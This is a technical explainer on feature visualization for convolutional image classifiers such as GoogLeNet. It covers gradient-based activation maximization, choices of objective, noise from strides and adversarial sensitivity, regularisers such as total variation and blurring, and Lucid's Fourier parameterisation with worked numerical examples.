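# Feature visualization for image classifiers: Fourier parameterisation, decorrelated colour, transformation robustness and low-frequency curricula

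## How an image is optimised to activate part of a network

Feature visualization is a method for studying a trained neural network by making pictures. A researcher picks one part of the network, and a program adjusts an image in small steps until that part responds strongly. The researcher then looks at the image for clues about what the part detects. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "ladybug" and "pineapple".

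A classifier computes its scores in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights fixed during training, and passes on new numbers called activations. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images through the 2010s, a layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Its output is a stack of grids called channels, each holding one filter's responses at every position. A single cell of a grid is a neuron. "Unit" means whichever part the researcher has chosen: a neuron, a channel, the score for a category, or a weighted mixture of neurons (a "direction" in the space of activations).

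Erhan, Bengio and colleagues proposed the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), calling it "activation maximization". They tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural scenes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman then applied it, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert put together what became the standard recipe, using a network called GoogLeNet.

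Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built GoogLeNet for that year's ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has 22 layers of weights and takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its repeating block, the Inception module, applies filters of three sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs, and the network is also called InceptionV1 after this module. Lucid, the software library released with the 2017 recipe, labels the modules from mixed3a to mixed5b, and these labels are common in the literature. GoogLeNet is now old, but the basic procedure still runs on later designs. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied it to three newer convolutional networks and to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

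### One step from random noise

Feature visualization keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input image, the reverse of what happens in training. The same calculus works for both because a neural network is differentiable in its input as well as its weights. Each of its operations is an addition, a multiplication or a simple function with a slope at almost every point, so the chain rule gives the rate at which any activation changes when any pixel changes.

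Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x. The update is then

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

where ∂a(x)/∂x is the gradient, a list with one rate of change for each number in the image, and η is a small positive step size.

Olah and colleagues use unit 11 of the layer mixed4a as one of their examples. The image starts as random noise. At GoogLeNet's input size, it has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The program first runs the image forward through the network to get the unit's activation, which will probably be low. It then works backward from the unit to the pixels, layer by layer, to compute the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues write out two of the backward rules. A rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, passes the gradient back only where its input was positive. A max-pooling step,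 which keeps the largest number in each small neighbourhood, passes the gradient back only to the position that held the largest number.

What arrives at the bottom is an array the size of the image. Suppose its entry for the red value of some pixel is +0.02. Raising that value by 0.1 should then raise the activation by about 0.002, which is next to nothing, but the update moves all 150,528 values together, each in its own helpful direction. To first order, with g for the gradient,

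a(x + ηg) ≈ a(x) + η‖g‖²

and ‖g‖², the sum of the squared entries, is never negative. So a small enough step cannot lower the activation, unless the gradient is zero and the step does nothing. The approximation holds only close to the current image, which is why the program has to recompute the gradient and go again, hundreds or thousands of times. Koop (2021), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the published sequence for this unit, with snapshots at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048.

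If the starting noise image leaves a neuron's rectifier output at zero, small pixel changes don't affect that output, so the gradient is zero and the optimisation can't start. The Lucid tutorial avoids this problem by optimising the value just before the rectifier.

The activation can also have the opposite problem and grow without limit, which is easiest to see in the first layer. Ignoring the rectifier, a neuron there computes a(x) = w·x + b, where w is its filter and b is a constant. The gradient is always w, so every step adds more of the filter to the image, and the activation keeps growing as the contrast rises. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the size of the image by rescaling it after each step to the average norm of the training examples. Simonyan and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty, maximising S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the score of a category and λ sets the strength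 of the penalty. Both methods control the overall strength of the image, which is a separate problem from the high-frequency noise that plain optimisation tends to produce.

Erhan and colleagues also repeated the search from nine random starting images per unit and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This isn't guaranteed, because the activation of a deep unit can have many local maxima. Their networks had only three hidden layers and their images were tiny, so the result may not hold for GoogLeNet.

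The usual choice is Adam rather than the plain update with one η for every parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014) designed Adam for training networks and described it in *Adam*, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists it as still among the most common optimisers in deep learning. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by about α·m/√v, where α is the chosen step size. Dividing by √v lets a parameter with consistently small gradients take steps of useful size and prevents one with large gradients from taking excessively large steps, so neither moves much more than α at a time. Olah and colleagues ran Adam with α = 0.05 for 2,560 steps.

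### Choosing what to maximise

The objective is the number that the optimisation is meant to raise. Olah and colleagues list five basic objectives. In the table, x and y give a position in a layer's grids, z is a channel, k is a category, and a colon in place of an index means all of its values.

| Objective | Number to raise | What the image tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] | One instance of a pattern, in one place |
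| Channel | layer[:, :, z], averaged | The same pattern again and again |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | layer[:, :, :]², summed | Whatever already excites the layer, exaggerated |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] | Evidence for category k |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | Evidence for k, or against its rivals |

A convolutional channel applies the same filter at every position, and each of its neurons is the filter's output at one position. A pattern that activates the filter therefore does so equally wherever it appears. In GoogLeNet's 4a module, called mixed4a in Lucid, each channel has 14 × 14 = 196 neurons, and averaging over all of them favours images that repeat the pattern everywhere. *Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for Lucid's sister library Lucent, explains the repetition this way. Lucent's neuron objective uses the central position by default. Olah and colleagues made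 most of their images with the channel objective, but the appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends trying the neuron objective from layer 4c on, where units begin to respond to things as complex as a dog on a leash.

DeepDream maximises the squares of a layer's activations. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so neurons that are already strongly active influence the image most, and faint resemblances become vivid. TensorFlow's tutorial on DeepDream compares the effect to a child finding shapes in clouds. The method is useful for surveying what a layer responds to, but it does not isolate a single unit.

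Objectives can also be added together. Olah and colleagues added the objectives for a neuron that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic. This is the simplest case of visualizing a direction in activation space. They found that random directions often look meaningful too, though less often than single neurons do.

That leaves the choice between the last two rows. A logit is the classifier's raw score for a category. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

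p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between logits. If three categories all have a logit of 2, each has probability 1/3. Raising the first logit to 7 increases that category's probability to 98.7%. Keeping the first at 2 and lowering the other two to −3 has the same effect, although the image contains no more evidence for the first category than before.

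Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits because an optimiser can raise a category's probability by suppressing the alternatives. They also tried maximising probabilities, but reported that the results "were not visually prominent". Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits. They offer the same explanation and a second one, that the softmax is hard to optimise through. The slope of the probability p_k with respect to its own logit is p_k(1 − p_k), which is about 0.001 when 1,000 categories are equally likely and approaches 0 as p_k approaches 1, whereas the slope of a logit with respect to itself is always 1.

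A known remedy for the second problem is to maximise the logarithm of the probability, z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), whose last term is called LogSumExp. Olah and colleagues found that this worked no better than maximising the raw probability. That is some evidence for the first explanation, though not strong evidence, since suppressing rival classes raises the logarithm just as it raises the probability. The gradient of log p_k is the gradient of p_k divided by p_k, so at any given image the two differ only in length, and Adam already cancels most differences of length, which left little room for the logarithm to help. Olah and colleagues leave the question open, and note that probabilities work well once a generative model keeps the image realistic.

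### Why not search a dataset?

An alternative to optimising an image is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this and saw several difficulties. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep and work out what they have in common, and only part of each photograph may have caused the activation.

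Olah and colleagues describe the last difficulty as one of separating cause from correlation. The photographs that most excite unit 6 of mixed4a show baseballs, while the optimised image shows stripes. For unit 240, the photographs show animal faces and the optimised image shows snouts. For unit 453, the photographs show clouds and the optimised image shows a general fluffiness. A photograph of a baseball contains a ball, its stitching and probably some grass, and a high activation doesn't reveal which of them caused it. Optimisation changes the pixels only in directions that raise the activation, so in principle a ball appears only if it contributes to the activation. Whether the images isolate causes in practice is disputed.

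Optimisation is also more flexible than searching for photographs. A researcher can generate an image that excites two neurons at once, or follow one unit through training, even if no suitable photograph exists. But photographs are real inputs, and they can show what excites a unit weakly or moderately as well as what excites it most, whereas optimisation usually produces one extreme example.

### Images as sums of waves

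So far the image has been a grid of pixels, but it is often more convenient to describe it as a sum of waves. Each wave has a spatial frequency, which is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry fine texture, sharp edges and pixel noise.

The discrete Fourier transform converts one description into the other. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 7, 3, 3, 3. It is the sum of three simple rows:

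- 4, 4, 4, 4 (the average, frequency 0)
- 2, 0, −2, 0 (one cycle across the row)
- 1, −1, 1, −1 (two cycles, the fastest that four pixels can hold)

The transform finds these ingredients by multiplying the row with a wave of each frequency and adding up. For a row of N pixels,

X_k = Σ_n x_n · exp(−2πi·kn/N)

and for the row above, X₀ = 16 and X₁ = X₂ = X₃ = 4. (X₃ is the mirror image of X₁ and adds nothing new when the pixels are ordinary real numbers.) Now shift the bright pixel one place to the right, giving 3, 7, 3, 3. The coefficient X₁ becomes −4i and X₂ becomes −4.

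Each coefficient is a complex number a + bi, so one can draw it as an arrow. The arrow's length, √(a² + b²), is the magnitude, which gives the strength of the wave. Its angle is the phase, which gives the wave's position. When the bright pixel moved in the example, every magnitude stayed the same. The phase of X₁ changed by 90 degrees because one pixel is a quarter of that wave's length, and the phase of X₂ changed by 180 degrees because one pixel is half the length of the shorter wave. The conversion loses no information. In an example from *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987), a row of 18 pixels becomes 18 numbers, the strengths of 9 sine waves and 9 cosine waves. A two-dimensional image works the same way, except that its waves also have an orientation.

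Field measured the magnitudes in six photographs of scenes without buildings or roads, from England and Greece. The scenes looked very different, but in all six the magnitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. A wave with 50 cycles across the picture has about a fiftieth of the magnitude of a wave with one cycle. Six photographs are a small sample, and Field names exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky. But there is a reason to expect the pattern as a rough average. If scenes look statistically alike from near and far, every doubling of frequency should contain about the same total energy. A 1/f fall in magnitude produces this result, because energy is proportional to the square of magnitude and so falls as 1/f², while the number of different waves between f and 2f grows as f².

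In an image of random pixels, the average magnitude is the same at every frequency. Most of the available waves have high frequencies, so about three quarters of the image's energy lies between half the maximum frequency and the maximum. In a natural image 224 pixels wide, the share would be closer to a seventh.

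## Why plain optimisation gives noise, and what penalties do about it

Running the basic update on GoogLeNet with nothing added raises the activation, but Olah and colleagues got images full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responded strongly. Carefully tuning the step size didn't help. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates it.

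They consider these patterns close relatives of adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step method for making them. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, then moves every number in the image by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, they changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph without visibly changing the photograph.

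Plain feature visualization uses the same machinery, with nothing to keep the result natural. Zhu and Cangelosi even use activation maximisation to produce adversarial examples. But there are three differences:

- **Starting point.** An adversarial example usually starts from a photograph, and a visualization usually starts from noise.
- **Size of the change.** The adversarial change has to be small. A visualization can move as far from its start as the optimiser takes it.
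- **Purpose.** The adversarial example is meant to cause a wrong answer. The visualization is meant to show what a unit detects, and for a channel in a middle layer there may be no right or wrong answer at all.

Noisy visualizations and adversarial examples both make a classifier respond strongly to a pattern that means nothing to people. However, a noisy visualization doesn't look like an ordinary photograph and isn't strictly an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed several compatible causes for the strong response.

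### Checkerboards in the gradient

Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, so the filter moves two positions at a time. Take a filter three pixels wide on a single row. Its first output depends on pixels 1 to 3, its second on pixels 3 to 5, and its third on pixels 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each feed two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 each feed one. If every weight is 1 and a gradient of 1 arrives at every output, the gradient along the middle of the row is 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others, regardless of the image.

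Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, described this uneven overlap in the deconvolution layers of image-generating networks and pointed out that the backward pass through a convolution is the same operation. A filter width divisible by the stride removes the uneven overlap but not necessarily the pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 × 2 filter, stride 2, and weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Every pixel feeds exactly one output, yet the gradient is −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and +1 at the other three. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 filter with stride 2, which occurs in the widely used ResNet-50. Only a quarter of the input positions get any gradient through such a layer, as *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes.

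Max-pooling adds a less orderly pattern because only the largest number in each neighbourhood gets any gradient, and its position varies. Odena and colleagues believe this explains the irregular fine noise they saw alongside the checkerboards. GoogLeNet halves its grid five times between the image and its last modules, so these patterns can arise at several scales.

Two experiments by Odena and colleagues show that strides leave marks on optimised images, though neither shows how much of the noise they account for. In the first, an image generator was trained against a discriminator, a second network that judges the generator's images and supplies the gradient for improving them. The images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, and a very mild one when that layer was ordinary. In the second, DeepDream produced severe artefacts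 when the network always saw the image in the same position, and weaker ones when the position changed at every step.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the number of values in an image. Consider a linear unit with activation w·x, where x has n values and the weights have average size m. Changing every value by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the activation by

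ε · m · n

GoogLeNet has 150,528 input values. With ε = 0.007 and, say, m = 0.01, the activation rises by about 10.5 when the sign of every change matches the gradient, because all the small contributions add up. To get the same rise from only 1% of the values, each would have to change by 0.7, a hundred times as much. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the typical change in activation would be ε · m · √n, or about 0.03.

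Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a truly linear classifier trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after the worst change with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 (blank) to 1 (ink). The added pattern had no obvious connection, to a human eye, with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Researchers dispute whether the argument carries over to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network switches between linear pieces more often along a line through the input in the adversarial direction than along one in a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) mentions another difficulty, that linear classifiers don't always suffer from adversarial examples, though its controlled experiments support the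 linear account. The dispute matters less for feature visualization because the optimiser recomputes the gradient after every step, so the network only has to be roughly linear over one step.

The sum ε · m · n explains why tiny changes matter, but not why they look like fine noise. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, found that convolutional networks become most sensitive to the frequencies that are common in their training images, which for natural images are the low and middle ones. They confirmed this by also training networks on images with the low frequencies filtered out. These results suggest that the noise doesn't arise simply because networks are more sensitive to high frequencies.

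The two observations are compatible because there are many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. If a network were equally sensitive to every wave, its gradient would have as much fine detail as random noise, with three quarters of the energy in the top half of the frequency range. If sensitivity instead fell with frequency f as 1/√f, the top half would still contain half of the energy, far more than in a natural image. So a network can respond less to each fine wave than to each coarse one and still have a gradient that looks like noise.

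### Fine patterns that carry information

The patterns may only look meaningless. A photograph contains fine regularities that people overlook, and training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the category. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* describes earlier work showing that one can train a classifier using only adversarial examples made with another network, so the nearly invisible changes must contain something that helps to tell categories apart.

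If a unit responds to a fine texture in real photographs, then some of the "noise" in its visualization correctly shows what it detects, and removing that noise makes the image prettier but less accurate. The other two causes, stride and arithmetic, don't create this problem, because the noise they produce is unrelated to the content of photographs.

A more recent proposal concerns superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Small effects on many features could then add up to a large response in another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changed a network's robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, a small image classifier, they tested only whether training for robustness changed superposition,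 and found that it did. They write that the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

### A test: networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training offers a way to test these ideas. At each training step, the program first searches for the small change to each training image that hurts the network most, and then updates the weights so that the network gets the changed image right. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

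max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)

where L is the error on image x with correct label y and δ is the change. If the noise in visualizations comes from sensitivity to small changes, it should fade in a network trained this way.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The adversarial training used image changes with a Euclidean length of at most ε = 3, on images with values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that is about 0.008 per value, or two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. They maximised the activations of single neurons in the layer just before the class scores, starting from noise or photographs. The search took 200 steps, with no penalty, no random transformations and no practical limit on how much the image could change.

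On the ordinary network the activation rose, but the images looked meaningless and often resembled their starting points. On the adversarially trained one, recognisable patterns appeared. The same neuron gave the same concept from different starting images, and the concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. The robustness had a price in accuracy:

| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | Adversarially changed photographs |
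|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Both networks had the same strides, pooling and number of input values, so the layer layout and input size can't produce the noise without some contribution from the learned weights. The strides may still contribute, since adversarial training may have produced weights that cancel the checkerboards. The result also doesn't separate the other two causes, because adversarial training suppresses sensitivity to small changes whether they are accidental or informative. Accuracy would be expected to drop if the ordinary network had been using informative fine patterns, but it could also drop because adversarial training is a harder task.

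Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated pictures of ImageNet categories by optimising images for the category's label in one adversarially trained network. The results looked realistic enough to compare with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently and that vary in content, the images scored 259 against BigGAN's 233. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, they did much worse, with 36.0 against 7.4. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which also fool the classifier behind the Inception Score. Using a robust network therefore doesn't entirely remove the connection with adversarial examples. The starting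 images also helped, because they were drawn from a statistical fit to photographs of the category and so already had plausible colours and layout.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. They picture natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A small random change u alters a network's output by about g·u, where g is the gradient. For random noise with variance σ², the average squared effect is σ²‖g‖², and the part of the noise that points off the surface contributes σ²‖g_off‖². The share of a network's sensitivity that lies off the surface is therefore

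‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the share of the gradient that points away from natural images. For very small noise, then, a network that mostly ignores unnatural changes must have a gradient that looks natural. This is close to a restatement. The substantial claim is that robust training reduces sensitivity mainly off the surface, even though it penalises changes in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues support that claim with experiments on three kinds of robust training. They also distinguish a regime of "excessive" robustness, so more isn't always better.

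*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found image-like gradients in robust networks of several architectures, including networks trained with a penalty on gradient size and no adversarial examples. The relation also held in reverse, as training a network to concentrate its gradient on image edges made it significantly more robust.

Adversarial training is seldom a practical remedy because it produces a different network, and clear pictures of a robust replacement reveal little about what GoogLeNet detects. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that the alternative, adding constraints to the optimisation, could do as well on ordinary networks. In their comparison, even regularised images of the layer before the class scores showed no recognisable concepts. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), however, reports high-quality results on non-robust networks using only parameterisation,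 random transformations and regularisation. Its method starts from a photograph and changes it towards a chosen class.

### Penalising differences between neighbours

A regulariser changes which image counts as best. Simonyan and colleagues used the penalty ‖x‖², but it doesn't penalise noise more than coarse patterns, because a fine wave and a coarse wave of equal strength have the same ‖x‖². A penalty R(x) that grows with fine detail can replace it.

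Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a penalty called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2}

Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel, and β controls how heavily large differences count. They wanted to reconstruct a photograph from a network's activations. They applied the same penalty to activation maximisation in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015).

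The choice of β is a compromise, which a row of eight pixels is enough to show:

| Row | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual ramp: 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Faint noise: 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

With β = 1, the edge is penalised no more than the ramp, and the faint noise is penalised nearly as much as either. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting left bright "spikes" in the image when the network contained pooling or other subsampling. Such a network constrains the image strongly at some positions and weakly in between. With β = 1, the way to satisfy those constraints with the smallest penalty is to put an abrupt change around a tiny spot, because a small spot has a short boundary. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes by penalising abrupt changes more heavily, but it also washed out the picture.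 As the table shows, the edge's penalty is then four times the ramp's and about fourteen times the noise's.

*SALVE* (2025) still uses total variation, together with the ‖x‖² penalty and random transformations, to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network re-expresses activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

### Blurring the image at each step

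Blurring the image slightly after every update also suppresses noise. *Feature Visualization* points out that this amounts to a penalty, even though the objective contains no penalty term.

Take a blur that replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Applied to a wave that repeats every L pixels, it returns the same wave multiplied by

b = ½ + ½ cos(2π/L) = cos²(π/L)

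The factor b is 0 for a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel (L = 2), 0.5 for L = 4, 0.99 for L = 32 and 0.9998 for L = 224. Now let X be the Fourier coefficient of one wave in the image, and G the coefficient of the same wave in the gradient. An update followed by a blur gives

X ← b(X + ηG) = X + bηG − (1 − b)X

Compare this with an ordinary update under the penalty ½ Σ λ_L |X_L|², which has a separate strength λ_L for each wave:

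X ← X + ηG − ηλ_L X

In both cases the last term shrinks the wave by a fixed fraction of its current strength. The fractions are equal when λ_L = (1 − b)/η, so blurring is an L2 penalty (a penalty on squared magnitude) whose weight depends on frequency. Blurring also shortens the step by the factor b, which makes almost no difference to long waves. For long waves, 1 − b = sin²(π/L) is close to π²/L², so the weight grows as the square of the frequency. Total variation with β = 2 sums squared differences between neighbours, and its weight grows the same way for long waves.

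Suppose the gradient increases every wave's amplitude by the same amount p at every step. Without blurring, all the waves grow forever. With blurring, each wave's amplitude settles at p · b/(1 − b), where the growth balances the shrinkage. That is p for the wave with L = 4, about 100p for L = 32 and about 5,000p for L = 224. Fine detail can still form, but it needs a much stronger gradient than coarse detail to reach the same amplitude.

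The trouble is that real detail has the same handicap. Here is the sharp edge after one and two blurs:

- Before: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1
- After one: 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, 1
- After two: 0, 0, 0.06, 0.31, 0.69, 0.94, 1, 1

After 100 blurs with nothing to restore it, an edge in a longer row becomes a ramp about 18 pixels wide. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place, and noise contains the same high frequencies without that alignment. The factor b depends only on frequency, so blurring weakens these high frequencies equally in edges and in noise.

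A bilateral filter is a blur designed to preserve edges. It also averages each pixel with its neighbours, but gives less weight to neighbours that differ more in brightness. Suppose each neighbour's usual weight is multiplied by exp(−d²/0.08), where d is the difference in brightness. Across the sharp edge, d = 1 and the factor is about 0.000004, so the edge barely changes. In the faint noise, d = 0.1 and the factor is 0.88, so the alternating values 0 and 0.1 become about 0.047 and 0.053 after a single pass. Noise as strong as an edge would also survive, so the filter works best if it runs often enough to keep the noise from building up.

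Tyka (2016), in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, used this method on GoogLeNet to make images of classes such as tarantula, pelican and artichoke. Tyka credits Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use filters such as blurs in this way. Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, instead credit Nguyen and colleagues (2015) with introducing image blurring. The evidence for bilateral filtering is the pictures themselves, and Olah and colleagues call it only a slight improvement on ordinary blurring.

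### The range from noise to photographs

Olah and colleagues order these methods by how strongly they constrain the image. Optimisation with no regularisation constrains it least and gives adversarial noise. Penalties on high frequencies, such as total variation and blurring, come next, followed by the requirement that the image still strongly activate its target after small random shifts and rotations. Learned priors, which use a separate model of natural images, constrain the result more strongly still. Using photographs from a dataset is the most constrained method, because it only allows a choice of which ones to show.

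With weak constraints, everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, but the image may be unlike the inputs the network normally receives. Stronger constraints make the image realistic, but some of its content may then come from the constraint, like the balls in the baseball photographs for unit 6 of mixed4a. Engstrom and colleagues similarly complain that regularisation in general makes it hard to tell the network's contribution from the built-in preference for good-looking images.

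How much this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If strides and arithmetic produce it, a penalty on high frequencies removes uninformative detail but also softens some edges. To the extent that the unit uses fine texture in real photographs, the same penalty hides part of what the unit responds to. Blurring the gradient instead of the image is hard to place on the range of regularisers, because it slows the growth of fine detail without changing which images score best.

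## Fourier parameterisation: changing the size of steps at each frequency

A penalty on high frequencies lowers the score of every image that contains fine detail. Taking larger steps for coarse waves than for fine ones also gives smoother images, without changing how images are scored. Rescaling the search directions in this way is called preconditioning. The standard recipe does it by changing which numbers the optimiser adjusts.

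Instead of pixels, the optimiser adjusts a list of Fourier coefficients z, and a fixed rule turns them into an image:

x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, s holds one positive number for each frequency, and ⊙ multiplies s and z entry by entry. The scale s(f) falls as the frequency f rises. The adjustable numbers z and the rule that turns them into pixels together make up a parameterisation. Because the rule is differentiable, the backward pass can continue from the pixels to z, as if the network had one more layer at its input.

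### The scale in the Lucid code

Lucid's scale appears in code that ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted from the library:

s(f) = √(wh) / max(f, 1/max(w, h))^p

w and h are the width and height of the image in pixels, and f is in cycles per pixel, so a wave that repeats every 4 pixels has f = 1/4. The exponent p controls how steeply the scale falls. Lucent's documentation gives a default of p = 1, which makes the scale proportional to 1/f.

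The formula puts a floor on the frequency because the average brightness has frequency 0, which would otherwise cause a division by zero. The floor gives the average brightness the same scale as the longest wave.

The factor √(wh) is bookkeeping. The inverse transform in the code divides by the number of pixels, wh. Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, write out the version that divides by the square root instead:

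x(m, n) = (1/√(wh)) Σ_j Σ_k X(j, k) · exp(2πi(jm/w + kn/h))

This version is orthonormal, which means that it preserves lengths: the squared pixel values add up to the same total as the squared magnitudes of the coefficients. Multiplying by √(wh) converts the first version into the second. For an image 224 pixels wide, that leaves these scales:

| Wave | Frequency f | Scale with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
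| Average brightness | 0 | 224 |
| One cycle across the image | 1/224 | 224 |
| Repeats every 32 pixels | 1/32 | 32 |
| Repeats every 4 pixels | 1/4 | 4 |
| Alternates from pixel to pixel | 1/2 | 2 |

After the inverse transform, the code divides the result by 4, mixes the three colour channels, and applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The pixels therefore stay valid however far the coefficients move.

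The real and imaginary parts of each coefficient start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01. The scale turns them into faint, cloudy noise with a 1/f spectrum. Most of the resulting pixel values are within 0.01 of mid-grey, so the starting image looks blank. This starting image doesn't last long, because Adam's first step moves every number by about the step size. In the standard recipe that is 0.05, five times the standard deviation of the starting values.

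### How a step in the coefficients moves the image

Leave out the sigmoid and the colour mixing for now. The image is then a linear function of the parameters, x = Az, where the matrix A does the scaling and the inverse transform. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, so a plain gradient step is

z ← z + ηAᵀg

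Multiplying both sides by A shows what happens to the image:

x ← x + ηAAᵀg

In pixel space the step would have been ηg, so the parameterisation multiplies the gradient by the matrix AAᵀ. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) makes the general point that preconditioning, which textbooks usually present as multiplying the gradient by a matrix, is equivalent to optimising in another parameterisation.

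For the Fourier parameterisation with an orthonormal transform, AAᵀ transforms the gradient into waves, multiplies each wave by s(f)², and transforms back. The scale is squared because it multiplies the gradient when computing the change in z, and then multiplies that change when converting it to a change in the image. (With complex coefficients, the transpose also has to flip the sign of the imaginary parts.)

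As an example, we can compare a wave with one cycle across the image to a wave with 32 cycles. Only the ratio of their scales matters, so we can set the first wave's scale to 32 and the second's to 1. We also assume that each wave has a strength of 0.1 in the pixel gradient.

| | Coarse wave | Fine wave | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale s | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Gradient for the coefficient z | 3.2 | 0.1 | 32 |
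| Change in the image, plain step with η = 1 | 102.4 | 0.1 | 1,024 |
| Change in z, Adam with α = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Change in the image, Adam | 1.6 | 0.05 | 32 |

Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which cancels the first factor of s. Only the second factor remains, so the ratio is 32 rather than 1,024. With an exponent of p instead of 1, the ratios would be 32^(2p) for plain gradient ascent and 32^p for Adam.

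Adam also cancels differences in gradient size that come from the network. If the fine wave had ten times the gradient of the coarse one, its disadvantage would shrink from 1,024 to about 102 under plain ascent but stay at 32 under Adam. This assumes the gradients keep the same sign from step to step. When a coefficient's gradient keeps changing sign, the gradient's running average is small compared with its typical size, and Adam moves the coefficient less.

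The 1/f scale suits Adam particularly well. If Adam moves every coefficient by the same amount, the image changes at each frequency in proportion to 1/f, roughly the pattern Field measured in photographs. With the same scale and a gradient of equal strength at every frequency, plain gradient ascent would change the image in proportion to 1/f², a much smoother pattern than that of a typical photograph.

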